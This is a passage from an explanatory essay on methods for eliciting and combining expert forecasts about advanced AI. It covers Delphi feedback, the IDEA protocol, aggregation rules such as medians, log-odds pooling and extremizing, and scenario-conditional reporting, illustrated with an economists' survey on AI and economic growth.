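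It is hard to judge how far any of this applies to advanced AI. Students answering almanac questions have little knowledge to exchange and no reputation at stake. Expertise seems to help. In an experiment by Jolson and Rossow that Rowe and Wright describe, professionals became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That is mildly encouraging for questions about the year AGI arrives and less so for questions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, though it is a single study. But in another experiment in Rowe and Wright's review, Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on almanac questions and worse on forecasts.

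None of these experiments tested forecasts of events decades away, because the experimenters needed to know the answers. A second round probably improves a forecast a little and can correct misreadings that averaging would leave in.

### Sending back reasons as well as medians

If an organizer sends back only a median, panelists learn what the others forecast but can't judge whether the others are right. In an experiment published in 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three kinds of second round: one with no feedback, one with means and medians, and one with other people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most in the group that received reasons. Its members changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be toward the correct answer. People who saw averages made bigger changes, which did not tend to improve their accuracy.

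Earlier work by Best (1974) also favored giving reasons along with medians, but Dalkey's experiment did not. Panelists whose second answers fell outside the middle half explained why, and the organizers gave the whole group a summary of their reasons. This group did no better than a control group. Dalkey thought that adding more opinions might bring little benefit, and he had not tried feeding back hard information.

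The difference may lie in whose reasons the panel saw. Dalkey followed the classical rule of collecting reasons only from people with unusual answers. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, since two people can give the same year for different reasons. In the bookkeeping example, the auditor's point about receipts was the most useful on the list, but under the classical rule the organizer would not have asked for it, because the auditor's estimate of 2045 was not outside the quartiles.

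The size of the advantage remains uncertain. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, cite a 2005 experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which statistics and arguments each improved accuracy over no feedback. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and firmly favored detailed reasons. They argue that Delphi can only work if the people furthest from the truth change their minds the most, and that panelists need good evidence of what the truth is. A median is poor evidence when a minority is right. A colleague's stated confidence is not much better, because panelists may take it as a mark of status when it is a weak sign of expertise.

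Even if reasons did nothing for the panelists' accuracy, an organizer would still have to collect them for the readers.

### Agreement without accuracy

Critics have long suspected that the Delphi method mainly gets people to agree. In the 1970s, Harold Sackman's *Delphi Critique* charged that the method relies on "manipulated group suggestion". Panelists see the middle of the distribution and the organizer asks outliers to explain themselves, which puts pressure on outliers to move toward the middle. The organizer can then present the narrow final range as a sign that the experts have worked out the answer.

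Dalkey's data support much of this complaint. The median influenced people's second answers much more than the truth did. The spread of answers shrank more than the typical error did, so the error was larger relative to the spread in round two than in round one. He concluded that "too much convergence" had occurred.

A simple model by Gürçay and colleagues shows how a group can converge without learning anything. They propose that a person's second estimate is a weighted average of her first estimate and the group's median:

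second estimate = (*c* / *n*) × first estimate + ((*n* − *c*) / *n*) × group median,

where *n* is the size of the group and *c* is the number of people she expects to be less accurate than she is. In a group of ten, someone who began with 2060, saw a median of 2034 and expected to beat five people would move to 2047. Under this rule nobody ever crosses the median. In a group with an odd number of members, the median therefore cannot change at all, however close together the answers become.

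In one experiment, undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania estimated 16 quantities, discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then estimated again alone. Their individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve on any. Estimates also became less spread out on 13 or 14 of the questions, depending on whether the researchers paid people for their own accuracy or for the group's.

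An individual can become more accurate just by moving toward a median that was already fairly good, but this doesn't improve a group forecast that consists of the median. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Gürçay and colleagues set out to explain, had found no gain in accuracy when people saw only one another's numbers. Anyone citing such experiments to support expert panels should check whether the group's answer improved or only its members' answers did.

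The best reply to the critics is that the group's answer improved somewhat with feedback (89 gains and 51 losses) and did not improve without it. Organizers can also reduce the pressure to conform by sending back reasons, leaving minority arguments in the panelists' own words, and ending the process once panelists stop changing their answers. Dalkey considered telling each panelist only their own rank in the group, which would remove the median as a target.

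The reply does not justify the narrow final range. Some of the narrowing in the bookkeeping example was legitimate, because one person had misread the question. The rest could be learning or deference, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone. A publisher who reports only the last round therefore gives readers too much confidence. Printing the first-round spread next to the final one takes one extra line and lets readers see how much of the agreement existed before anyone knew what the others thought.

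Asking for a range instead of a single year can help too. In two experiments, Dalkey asked panelists for their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, which they gave without difficulty. In the second, the group median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one. When he combined the panelists' ranges into one distribution, it was about three times as wide as the spread of single answers. So even in the first round, the spread of people's best guesses can greatly understate how unsure they are. Rowe and Wright warn that people asked for their median first tend to stay too close to it when they give the other values.

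### Panels that talk

Written feedback is slow and a poor way to settle what a question means, so some organizers let panelists make a private estimate, talk, and then make a second private estimate. In the studies that Rowe and Wright review, this approach did better than Delphi in two cases, worse in one, and not notably differently in three.

Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol largely for environmental and biosecurity questions. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Panelists first study the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator then shows them all the answers and leads a discussion, in person or online, in which they talk about what the words mean, compare their evidence and look for reasons they could be wrong. Each panelist then makes a second private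 estimate, and the organizer combines these second estimates mathematically.

Unlike a classical Delphi panel, an IDEA panel talks openly and makes exactly two estimates. The facilitator does not seek agreement and tells the panel so. That should weaken the pressure Sackman complained of, though open discussion brings back some of the risk that the most fluent speaker will sway the panel. For a question about AGI, discussing the wording could be the most useful part. If a facilitator had asked each of the AI Futures forecasters to restate their question, their different assumptions about a government slowdown might have emerged within an afternoon.

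Panelists do not always reach agreement, even after months of discussion with money at stake. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of catastrophe and human extinction from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. They worked alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then in mixed teams. In the final stage, they could read another team's writing and revise their forecasts again. The organizers rewarded participants for writing persuasive reasons.

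Very few panelists changed their minds. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

This is nearly the reverse of what happened to Dalkey's students, probably in large part because of the subject. A student with a vague idea about African telephones has no reason to defend it, whereas someone who has spent ten years thinking about AI risk has already heard most of the arguments against her view, and no fact available in 2022 could prove her wrong. Bolger and Wright also note that people usually give their own opinion too much weight and other people's too little, which could have been true of both sides of the tournament.

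A publisher who reported one median for all 169 participants would have described neither group well. The groups' failure to converge suggests that their disagreement went beyond facts that one side had and the other lacked, and that finding out what they disagree about takes questions designed for that purpose. More discussion of the same kind would probably not help.

A larger panel would not necessarily produce better forecasts. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the group whose opinions a forecaster saw and the diversity of those opinions. Group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them.

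### Turning reasons into something readers can use

LEAP's researchers have analyzed 1.7 million words of rationales, which would take a person about 113 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Someone has to summarize the rationales in a page or two, and how they do so determines which assumptions the public sees.

The usual technique is called coding. Researchers read a sample of rationales, then list and define categories such as "shortage of computing power" or "AI speeds up AI research". Coders then mark every rationale with the categories that apply. For their economic survey, Karger and colleagues had a language model do the marking and had people check its work. A model can cover every answer, but it can also make the same mistake thousands of times. For instance, it might mark "I don't expect regulation to matter" as a concern about regulation. Human checkers should therefore code a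 random sample without seeing the model's labels. The researchers should publish the rate of agreement for each category, because a high overall rate can hide poor results in a rare but important one.

Coding also tends to lose the direction of a reason. If two forecasters cite computing power, one may expect plenty and the other a shortage. A category without a direction groups them together, so readers will see a shared concern instead of a disagreement. It is better to record whether each reason made the forecast earlier or later, or higher or lower, and to print a short quotation for each side.

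A more serious mistake is to treat the most frequent reasons as the most influential. Suppose 100 panelists forecast when AGI will arrive. Sixty mention that AI systems still make too many errors, and their median forecast is 2045, the same as the median of the 40 who don't mention errors. Only ten mention that AI could automate AI research, and their median is 2032. A chart of the most common reasons would put errors at the top and automated research near the bottom, even though, of the two, only automated research might help explain why the panelists' forecasts differ.

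How often people mention a reason can be a misleading guide to how much it influenced their estimates. They tend to mention reasons that the background material has just reminded them of or that take one sentence to write. They may leave out an assumption so basic that they don't notice it, such as continued peace between the United States and China. LEAP's prizes for the best reasons and the tournament's incentives for persuasive ones encourage people to write good arguments, but the argument most likely to impress a judge is not always the one that influenced the writer's own estimate.

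Comparing the forecasts of people who do and do not mention a reason, as in the imaginary panel, is better than counting mentions, but it doesn't prove that the reason influenced the forecasts. The ten who wrote about automated research may have expected early AGI for some other reason and added the argument afterwards. The direct method is to ask each panelist, while the survey is still open, which single reason matters most and what their estimate would be if that reason turned out to be false. An assumption belongs beside the published number if dropping it would move a panelist's estimate from 2032 to 2050, but readers can safely skip one that would move it by only six months, however many others gave the same reason.

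## Combining the estimates

Suppose four panelists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The organizer could publish the median, 7.5%, or the mean, 16.5%. The mean is more than twice the median even though both come from the same forecasts, so the choice of formula needs as much care as the wording of the question.

### From many probabilities to one

Besides the median and the mean, an organizer can use a trimmed mean, which drops the same number of answers from the top and the bottom and averages the rest.

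The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% becomes 10/90, or 1 to 9. The organizer converts every answer to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the root that matches the number of answers, and converts the result back to a probability. For the four panelists, the combined odds are

(1/99 × 5/95 × 10/90 × 50/50)^(1/4) ≈ 0.088,

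which is a probability of about 8.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result.

The rules differ most in how they respond to an extreme answer.

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | If the 1% had been 0.01% | If the 50% had been 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Trimmed mean (one answer dropped at each end) | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Mean | 16.5% | 16.3% | 26.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.1% | 2.7% | 13.2% |

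The median protects against typing errors and unreasonable answers. But it would still be 7.5% if the most worried panelist had answered 11%, and on a question about catastrophe that panelist may know something the others don't. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median, though on a panel of four it is the same as the median. On a panel of 100, dropping ten answers at each end still leaves 80 to average.

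*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, argues for the mean. It considers two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and a reader who has no idea which of them to trust. The geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, but the post recommends the plain average, 5.5%. If each expert has an even chance of being right, the probability of the event is half of 1% plus half of 10%. An insurer who has to pay for the catastrophe should care about this number. The mean's weakness is that it barely changes when a panelist answers 0.01% instead of 1%, even though 0.01% is a hundred times smaller.

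The geometric mean of odds does reflect that difference, but it may be too sensitive to very low answers. A single answer of zero makes the group forecast zero, whatever everyone else believes. Survey answers about human extinction can change enormously with the answer format, so a rule that depends heavily on the smallest answers is risky for that subject.

### Pushing the average toward 0 or 1

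Simple averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, as *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes. Extremizing corrects this by moving the average away from 50%. The usual method is to average the log odds, multiply by a number *a* greater than 1, and convert back:

log odds of the group = *a* × (average of the forecasters' log odds).

With *a* = 1.5, the 8.1% in the example becomes 2.5%.

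The best-known test of this method is *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which applied a one-parameter version to forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. This version outperformed several widely used rules.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining and rewarding forecasts, gives an example of how averaging forecasts can produce the wrong answer. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw the same flip, the right group forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4. Any average of 2/3 and 2/3 is still 2/3, which counts the two flips as one piece of evidence.

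Random error is another reason to extremize a mean. Someone whose considered view is 2% can err upward by 20 points but downward by only two, so errors pull the mean of low probabilities upward. This affects the median much less, so *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) uses different extremizing settings for the mean and the median.

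How far to extremize depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the adjustment should shrink as experts share more information, and in some cases the organizer should move the average toward the middle instead. In the model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small step toward the extremes is more likely to improve the forecast than to harm it whenever forecasters have different amounts of information, but this result does not cover larger steps.

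Forecasters of advanced AI have mostly read the same METR charts and company announcements. Extremizing their combined forecast, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%, makes more sense when forecasters have different evidence, so the case for it here is weak.

Extremizing causes a worse problem for rare catastrophes, because moving an average away from 50% makes sense only if the forecasters would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends including the actual starting probability in the formula. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and separate, independent evidence raises each of them to 8%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should estimate about 43%. Extremizing the two answers with *a* = 2 gives 0.75%, which is lower than where the experts started. An organizer who applies a formula tuned on geopolitical questions to the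 risk of extinction could therefore report a reduced risk when the experts' evidence points to an increased one.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied many rules for combining forecasts to data from geopolitical tournaments and separated the gains in accuracy into three sources: less random noise, less bias, and better use of the forecasters' information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods improved all three. If nearly everyone on an AI panel underestimates progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute suspected of LEAP's median expert, a simple average will underestimate it too.

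### Giving some panelists more weight

Every rule so far counts each panelist equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known alternative that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Along with the questions of interest, each expert answers usually ten or more test questions from the same field, and the organizer knows the true values for these. Experts give quantiles, such as the 5%, 50% and 95%, and the organizer scores their test answers in two ways. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside and outside an expert's ranges as often as the stated probabilities imply. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. Experts who do well on both receive more weight.

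*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared ways of combining answers from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected about three quarters of the individual experts as inaccurate judges of their own uncertainty. The test rejected the equally weighted average of the experts' distributions in only two of the 49 studies, and the performance-weighted average in three. This is strong evidence for combining experts, whatever the weights.

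The advantage of performance weighting was its narrower ranges. Its combinations averaged 1.01 for informativeness, compared with 0.49 for equal weights, and they had the best product of the two scores in 40 studies. But the comparison favors performance weighting, because Cooke used the same test questions to set the weights and to grade the result. He refers readers to other work for tests on questions that were not used to set the weights.

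An AI panel could use its short-term questions as test questions. LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores, for example, can be checked within a year or two. But someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into 2045, and nobody can check this before then. With only ten or so test questions, luck will also affect the weights. A panel could reasonably publish a performance-weighted forecast alongside the unweighted one, but not in place of it.

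Researchers have also tried to identify good forecasters before any outcome is known by scoring people against one another's answers. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* uses these scores to decide whose forecasts to include in a mean or an average of log odds. If most of a panel makes the same mistake, the people who make it will look accurate, which limits the method's appeal for questions about AGI.

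Weights can also correct for who chose to take part. The economists who answered the survey by Karger and colleagues were less experienced and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave each economist a weight based on experience and continent so that the sample resembled the invitation list. This made the growth forecasts slightly to moderately more cautious and the labor-force forecasts more extreme, but both changes were within the margin of uncertainty. Such weights cannot correct for traits the researchers did not measure. People willing to spend about eight hours on a survey about AI may well view AI differently from people who aren't.

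A publisher who reports one number for several groups has weighted them, perhaps unintentionally. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist in the survey forecast annual growth of 3.5% for 2045–2049, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. The median for "all experts" was 4.0%. The researchers recruited 47 AI experts and 64 economists, and the combined median would probably have been higher if they had recruited more AI experts than economists. Unless a publisher can defend a particular mix, it is better to report each group's forecast separately.

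### Averaging years or averaging probabilities

There are two obvious ways to average forecasters' distributions for the arrival of AGI. One is to take each forecaster's 10% quantile and average those years, then do the same for the 50% quantile, the 90% quantile and so on. The other is to pick a year, average the probabilities that forecasters give to AGI arriving by then, and repeat this for every year. Averaging probabilities produces the pooled distribution, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. If *F* is a forecaster's probability of arrival by a given year, *Q* is the year at a given quantile and *w* is the forecaster's weight, then

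pooled probability by year *x* = *w*₁*F*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*x*) + …

averaged year at quantile *q* = *w*₁*Q*₁(*q*) + *w*₂*Q*₂(*q*) + …

Suppose one forecaster's belief is a bell curve centered on 2035 with a standard deviation of three years, and another's is centered on 2055 with a standard deviation of five. Averaging their quantiles gives a bell curve centered on 2045 with a standard deviation of four years, which puts about 79% of the probability between 2040 and 2050. Averaging their probabilities instead puts about 10% there, because the first forecaster gives that decade about 5% and the second about 16%. The resulting distribution has two peaks, one around each forecaster's favored date, and its 80% range runs from about 2032 to 2059.

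Both averages have the same mean, but their spreads differ. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the pooled distribution is

average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means.

In the example this sum is 17 + 100 = 117, so most of the variance comes from disagreement. As Cooke shows, the variance of the quantile average is never larger than the first term, and it stays the same however far apart the forecasters are. If the second forecaster's estimate moved to 2155, the quantile average would move half a century later, but its variance would not change.

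Quantile averaging can still give better forecasts. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) compared the two methods on economists' growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and quantile averages did better. A theoretical reason to expect this is that if every forecaster is well calibrated and they disagree at all, averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that is too wide.

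Cooke found the reverse. The statistical test rejected the quantile average in 28 of his 49 studies, 15 of them even at the 0.1% level, but rejected the equally weighted average of probabilities in only two. The quantile averages were much narrower and too often missed the true value. The results probably conflict because the forecasters differed. Most of Cooke's experts were badly calibrated, and when experts' ranges are too narrow, the extra width of the probability average makes up for some of their overconfidence. Professional economists who forecast the same series every quarter are probably better calibrated because they have had a lot of practice.

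No such test is available for the arrival of AGI, or for any forecast that assumes a scenario that may never happen. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, faced the same problem with epidemic projections and recommend choosing a method based on why the forecasts differ. If each forecast is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the organizer should average quantiles so that the noise cancels. The organizer should average probabilities if the forecasts describe different ways the world might work, so that the combined forecast includes all of them.

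Howerton and colleagues tested this on simulated outbreaks with four models. When some models assumed that immunity fades and others that it lasts, one of the quantile average's peaks fell between the two likely case counts, where few outbreaks would end. The pooled distribution scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes. For the size of the largest weekly peak, which fading immunity hardly affects, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes. That rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the rates the models assumed. After they added a fifth model with an outlying assumption, dropping the highest and lowest probability at each point improved the pooled distribution's score for the weekly peak on 69% of outcomes.

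Disagreement about AGI looks more like the dispute about immunity than like noise. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 and someone who expects decades of bottlenecks have different models of the world, and the truth is unlikely to be a compromise between the two models. Trimming is also harder to defend here than in the simulation, where the outlying model was deliberately made wrong.

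The economic survey shows how much the choice of method can matter. Karger and colleagues asked economists for their 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of annual growth in 2045–2049, assuming rapid AI progress. For their main results, they took the median of the answers at each quantile, which gave a 90% quantile of 7.0%. They also fitted a curve to each economist's three answers and pooled the curves, which gave a 90% quantile of 8.43%. A quarter of the economists gave a 90% quantile of 10% or more. These high answers raise the pooled 90% quantile, but the median would still be 7.0% if they had all been 30%.

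For growth in 2025–2029 under the same assumption, the two methods gave almost the same 10% quantile (1.2%) but different 90% quantiles (5.5% and 6.42%). The economists therefore disagreed mainly about how high growth could go, which the medians alone would not show. The gap between the 90% quantiles is only partly due to the averaging method, because the pool for the rapid scenario also weights each economist by how likely she thought that scenario was. The researchers consider the medians probably more accurate and use the pool to show the full range of expert views.

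A forecaster who gives a 15% chance that AGI will never arrive has no year for her 90% quantile, so the panel's 90% quantiles have no average. Their median still works if fewer than half of the panelists lack a 90% quantile. Averaging probabilities always works, because her 15% counts toward the panel's probability of "never".

### When the parts do not match the whole

Combining conditional forecasts creates a problem whether one uses the mean or the median. For example, two experts may each estimate how likely a scenario is and how likely serious harm is if the scenario occurs.

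| | Expert A | Expert B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario occurs | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Harm, if the scenario occurs | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| The scenario occurs and harm follows | 6% | 5% | 5.5% |

Neither expert puts the chance of harm through this scenario above 6%, and the mean of their estimates is 5.5%. A reader who sees only the first two means will multiply them and get 10.5%, even though both experts are consistent and the arithmetic in each row is correct.

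The gap arises because the expert who considers the scenario likely also considers it fairly safe. In general,

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance measures whether people who give the scenario a high probability also give a high probability of harm within it. Here it is −5 percentage points. If the people who expected the scenario were also the most worried about it, the covariance would be positive and multiplying the means would understate the risk.

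To get a conditional forecast that agrees with the 5.5%, the organizer divides it by the 35% chance of the scenario, which gives 15.7%. Written out for any number of forecasters, where *S* is the scenario and *H* is the harm, the formula is

pooled P(*H* given *S*) = Σ *w*ᵢ Pᵢ(*S*) Pᵢ(*H* given *S*) / Σ *w*ᵢ Pᵢ(*S*).

Each forecaster's conditional estimate gets a weight proportional to the probability she gave the scenario, so expert A's estimate counts six times as much as expert B's. Karger and colleagues used this weighting when they pooled estimates for the rapid-progress scenario.

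There is a good argument for giving expert A more weight than expert B, since A will have been less surprised if the scenario occurs. The argument is weaker when forecasting the scenario and forecasting the harm take different skills. Expert B might be an epidemiologist who knows little about the pace of AI but a great deal about what a released pathogen would do. A rule that gives B almost no weight because B was skeptical about AI progress would not help a minister who asks what to prepare for if the scenario happens. For that purpose, the plain mean of 30% is easier to defend, provided that nobody multiplies it by 35%.

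In some surveys the mismatch is small. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.0%, 2.8% and 3.5% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting them by the average scenario probabilities (38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%) gives about 2.6%, close to the economists' median unconditional forecast of 2.5%. Any publisher can do this check quickly, and a large gap suggests that something in the individual answers needs explaining.

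The geometric mean avoids this particular conflict. If the organizer applies it to all the possible outcomes at once, the pooled chance of harm given the scenario is 25%, the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds for the experts' 10% and 50% estimates. The method is also what statisticians call externally Bayesian, meaning that pooling before or after updating on new evidence gives the same answer. Suppose two forecasters are at 10% and 50%, and a discovery multiplies everyone's odds by four. Averaging their probabilities and then updating gives 63%, while updating first and then averaging gives 55%. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer is 57% in either order.

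But with the geometric mean, the group forecast for one scenario can depend on how finely the organizer divides up the others. Suppose one forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Taking the geometric mean for each scenario and rescaling so that the total is 100% gives rapid progress 15%, even though both forecasters gave it 10%. If the organizer first merges slow and moderate into "not rapid", the result is 10%.

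The statistician Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that, with at least three possible outcomes, only weighted averages of probabilities always avoid this problem. Such an average is externally Bayesian only if one forecaster gets all the weight. Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed this and related results in 1986. No simple rule has every desirable property, so an organizer has to decide which inconsistency matters least.

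### Choosing a rule for the purpose

The median is a sensible default for the best single estimate of a probability from a panel forecasting AI. It is easy to explain, and a careless answer of 0% or 90% can't move it far. If a decision depends on expected losses, the mean should be reported too, because the high estimates contribute much of the expected loss. Extremizing is better left until a panel has a track record on similar questions. For a date or a quantity, the median of the forecasters' values at each quantile is a reasonable estimate if they are well calibrated and broadly agree about how the world works.

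To show disagreement, the organizer should average probabilities and publish the pooled distribution. For the imaginary panel split between 2030 and 2060, the pooled distribution would have peaks at both dates, whereas averaging quantiles would put nearly all the probability around 2045. The pooled distribution may be too wide to be the most accurate forecast, and the organizer should explain in the caption that it combines each person's uncertainty with the differences between people's forecasts.

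The scenario probabilities in a table should be means, because mean probabilities always add up to 100% and medians often don't. In the economic survey, the general public's medians were 30% for slow progress, 45% for moderate and 19% for rapid, which add up to only 94%. The conditional forecasts can be plain means or medians, as long as the column heading makes clear that they are what the panel expects if the scenario happens. The organizer should calculate the overall risk from each panelist's joint probabilities and print it separately, with a warning not to multiply the columns.

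Whatever the purpose, the organizer should choose the rule before seeing the answers, because someone who has already seen both 7.5% and 16.5% can pick the more convenient one. Computing the result under several rules also helps. Howerton and colleagues point out that choosing the best rule matters less if all the rules lead to the same decision. If a minister would act at 16.5% but not at 7.5%, she needs to see the four individual answers.

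## Reporting forecasts separately for each scenario

A minister who sees four individual answers can tell how far apart the panelists are, but not whether they expect different progress in AI or expect the same progress to have different effects. Splitting the forecast by scenario helps distinguish the two. Panelists estimate the probability of each scenario, then forecast the outcome assuming it occurs. They also give an unconditional forecast, which the organizer can compare with the one their other answers imply.

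### What has to add up

For an event that either happens or doesn't, the law of total probability ties one person's answers together. If *H* is the event, then

P(*H*) = P(slow) × P(*H* given slow) + P(moderate) × P(*H* given moderate) + P(rapid) × P(*H* given rapid).

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15% to slow, moderate and rapid progress, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10% in those scenarios. Her overall chance has to be 0.4% + 0.9% + 1.5% = 2.8%. If she gives 1% as her unconditional forecast, at least one of her answers is wrong, and the organizer should ask her which one she wants to change. More than half of the 2.8% comes from rapid progress, the scenario she considers least likely, and readers couldn't tell that from the total alone.

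The same rule holds for the mean of a quantity such as economic growth, but not for the median. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 15% chance and is certain that growth will be 10% a year if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Her mean forecast is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 3.2%. Her median is 2%, because she gives 2% growth an 85% chance. If she decided that rapid progress would bring growth of 30%, her mean would rise to 6.2% but her median would still be 2%.

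One person's unconditional median must still lie between her lowest and highest conditional medians. For a whole panel, even the mean conditional forecasts, weighted by the mean scenario probabilities, may not add up to the mean unconditional forecast, as the answers of experts A and B showed. A publisher should therefore expect the printed numbers to agree only roughly.

### Economists' forecasts by scenario

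Karger and colleagues used this structure for their survey on AI and the American economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey, and excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. They also invited a group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from that group.

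Respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but not how widely it is used, so each respondent had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt it.

The researchers then checked every set of answers for consistency, including whether the scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether the conditional forecasts were compatible with the unconditional one. They contacted people whose answers failed and let them revise. If someone didn't revise, the researchers removed only the forecasts that failed certain checks. The revisions and removals changed the group results very little.

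The economists' median forecasts for mid-century appear below, with their average probability for each scenario in the headings. The weighted average, calculated from the published figures, extends the earlier check on growth to five other outcomes.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow (38.6%) | Moderate (47.4%) | Rapid (14.0%) | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
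| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households, 2050 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |

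The last two columns are close in every row, although these are all medians and nothing forces them to match.

The economists expect much better AI but nearly ordinary growth. They gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, and the moderate scenario already includes AI that can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days. Their unconditional growth forecast was 2.5%, and someone who saw only that figure would probably conclude that they don't expect much from AI. Their most common reason for the growth forecast was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

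Even with rapid progress, the growth forecast of 3.5% is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. According to Karger and colleagues, the extra percentage point would still make the economy of 2050 worth $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast.

Reporting the scenarios separately also lets readers use their own probabilities. A reader who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% can combine them with the economists' growth forecasts and get about 3.0%. She would be relying on their forecasts for a scenario that most of them consider unlikely and may not have thought about very hard. But if she accepts the economists' view of AI's effects, she can see that even a large change in her view of AI progress moves the growth forecast by only half a percentage point.

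The scenarios end in 2030, but the growth forecasts in the table cover a period that begins 15 years later. A respondent who assumes slow progress until 2030 can still expect a breakthrough in 2033. The 2.0% in the slow column therefore assumes only that AI progress is slow until 2030, and it would be a mistake to use it as a forecast for a world where progress stays slow.

The other groups' answers show where they differ from economists.

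| | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth 2045–2049, unconditional | Growth 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | Median 10% and 90% quantiles, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

AI experts considered rapid progress only slightly more likely than economists did, but they expected much more growth from it. The scenario columns therefore show that the two groups disagree mostly about how AI affects an economy. The unconditional medians of 2.5% and 3.0% show a small difference between the groups but not the reason for it.

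The AI experts' forecasts fail this check. Their median growth forecasts were 2.6% for slow progress and 4.0% for moderate progress, and weighting all three scenarios gives about 3.7%, well above their unconditional forecast of 3.0%. This gap could arise even if every expert was consistent, because some expected very high growth and the median of a lopsided set of answers can be far from the mean. A publisher should still look at the individual answers before printing 3.0% as the AI experts' view.

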